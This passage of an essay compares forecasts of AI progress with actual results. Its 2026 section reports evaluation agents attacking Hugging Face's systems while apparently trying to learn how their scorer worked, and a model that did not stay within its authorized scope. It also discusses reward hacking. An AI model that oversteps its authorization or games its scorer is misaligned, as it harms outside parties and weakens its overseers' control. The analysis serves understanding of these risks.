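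The mathematics result was four times the forecast, which would count as radical outperformance if the forecasters had been the designers. It would narrowly fail to count if measured by wrong answers, because the systems got 49.7 per cent wrong and the forecasters expected 87.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.57. The only shortfall in the table was on the test of resistance to deliberate trickery, which measures reliability more than ability.

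The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. By 2025, four of the questions about AI test results had answers. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) about 10 per cent. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

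Trend lines have also been too low in at least one field. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI systems' newest results on carrying out cyber tasks by themselves were above the earlier trend.

None of this shows that the developers were surprised. A model can exceed every outside forecast and still disappoint the company that built it. Once a test becomes well known, developers also have a strong incentive to work on improving their scores, while forecasters may be predicting scores without that effort.

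A product announcement is partly a promise to customers, and some developers have had to admit that they were too hopeful. In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of its assistant Siri that could draw on a user's messages and carry out tasks in other apps. The following March, it postponed these features and said they would take longer than it had thought. Apple fell short on time and reliability, much as the weapons programmes that RAND studied did. AI developers may well be roughly right about what their models will score, too hopeful about when products will work, and less surprised by progress than everyone else.

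### Behaviour in 2026

Developers don't publish comparable forecasts of behaviour, such as how often a new model will do something they have forbidden, so we can only compare what the model did with what they intended.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation and had not authorized them to attack a real company.

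The agents were far more capable than the boat in CoastRunners, but their failure partly resembles the boat's. METR thought their main motive was apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, the agents were very good at pursuing something close to the score and did serious harm along the way. However, this is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and it doesn't establish that training had rewarded similar behaviour before.

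OpenAI also at least partly anticipated the break-in, since it wouldn't have tried to isolate the agents if it had been sure that they would stay within bounds. It was probably in a similar position to the engineers at Three Mile Island, who knew that valves can stick but didn't foresee what would follow.

Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, not a lack of ability. Because the company found the fault before release, it could discard or retrain the model, as Schulte and colleagues discarded their broken mutants.

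We can't calculate a failure rate from these two cases, because AI agents that do routine work without problems don't make the news. The 700 agents took part in the same evaluation and acted together, so they don't count as 700 separate failures. They are more like many bridges built to one faulty design.

Developers have less reason to expect pleasant surprises in a model's behaviour than in its abilities. Training tends to keep unplanned features that improve a model's test results, but it removes features that make the model overstep its instructions only if overstepping lowers the score. The program that optimised the wrong score in 2016 could only crash a boat in a video game, but the same fault can do more damage in a more able model.
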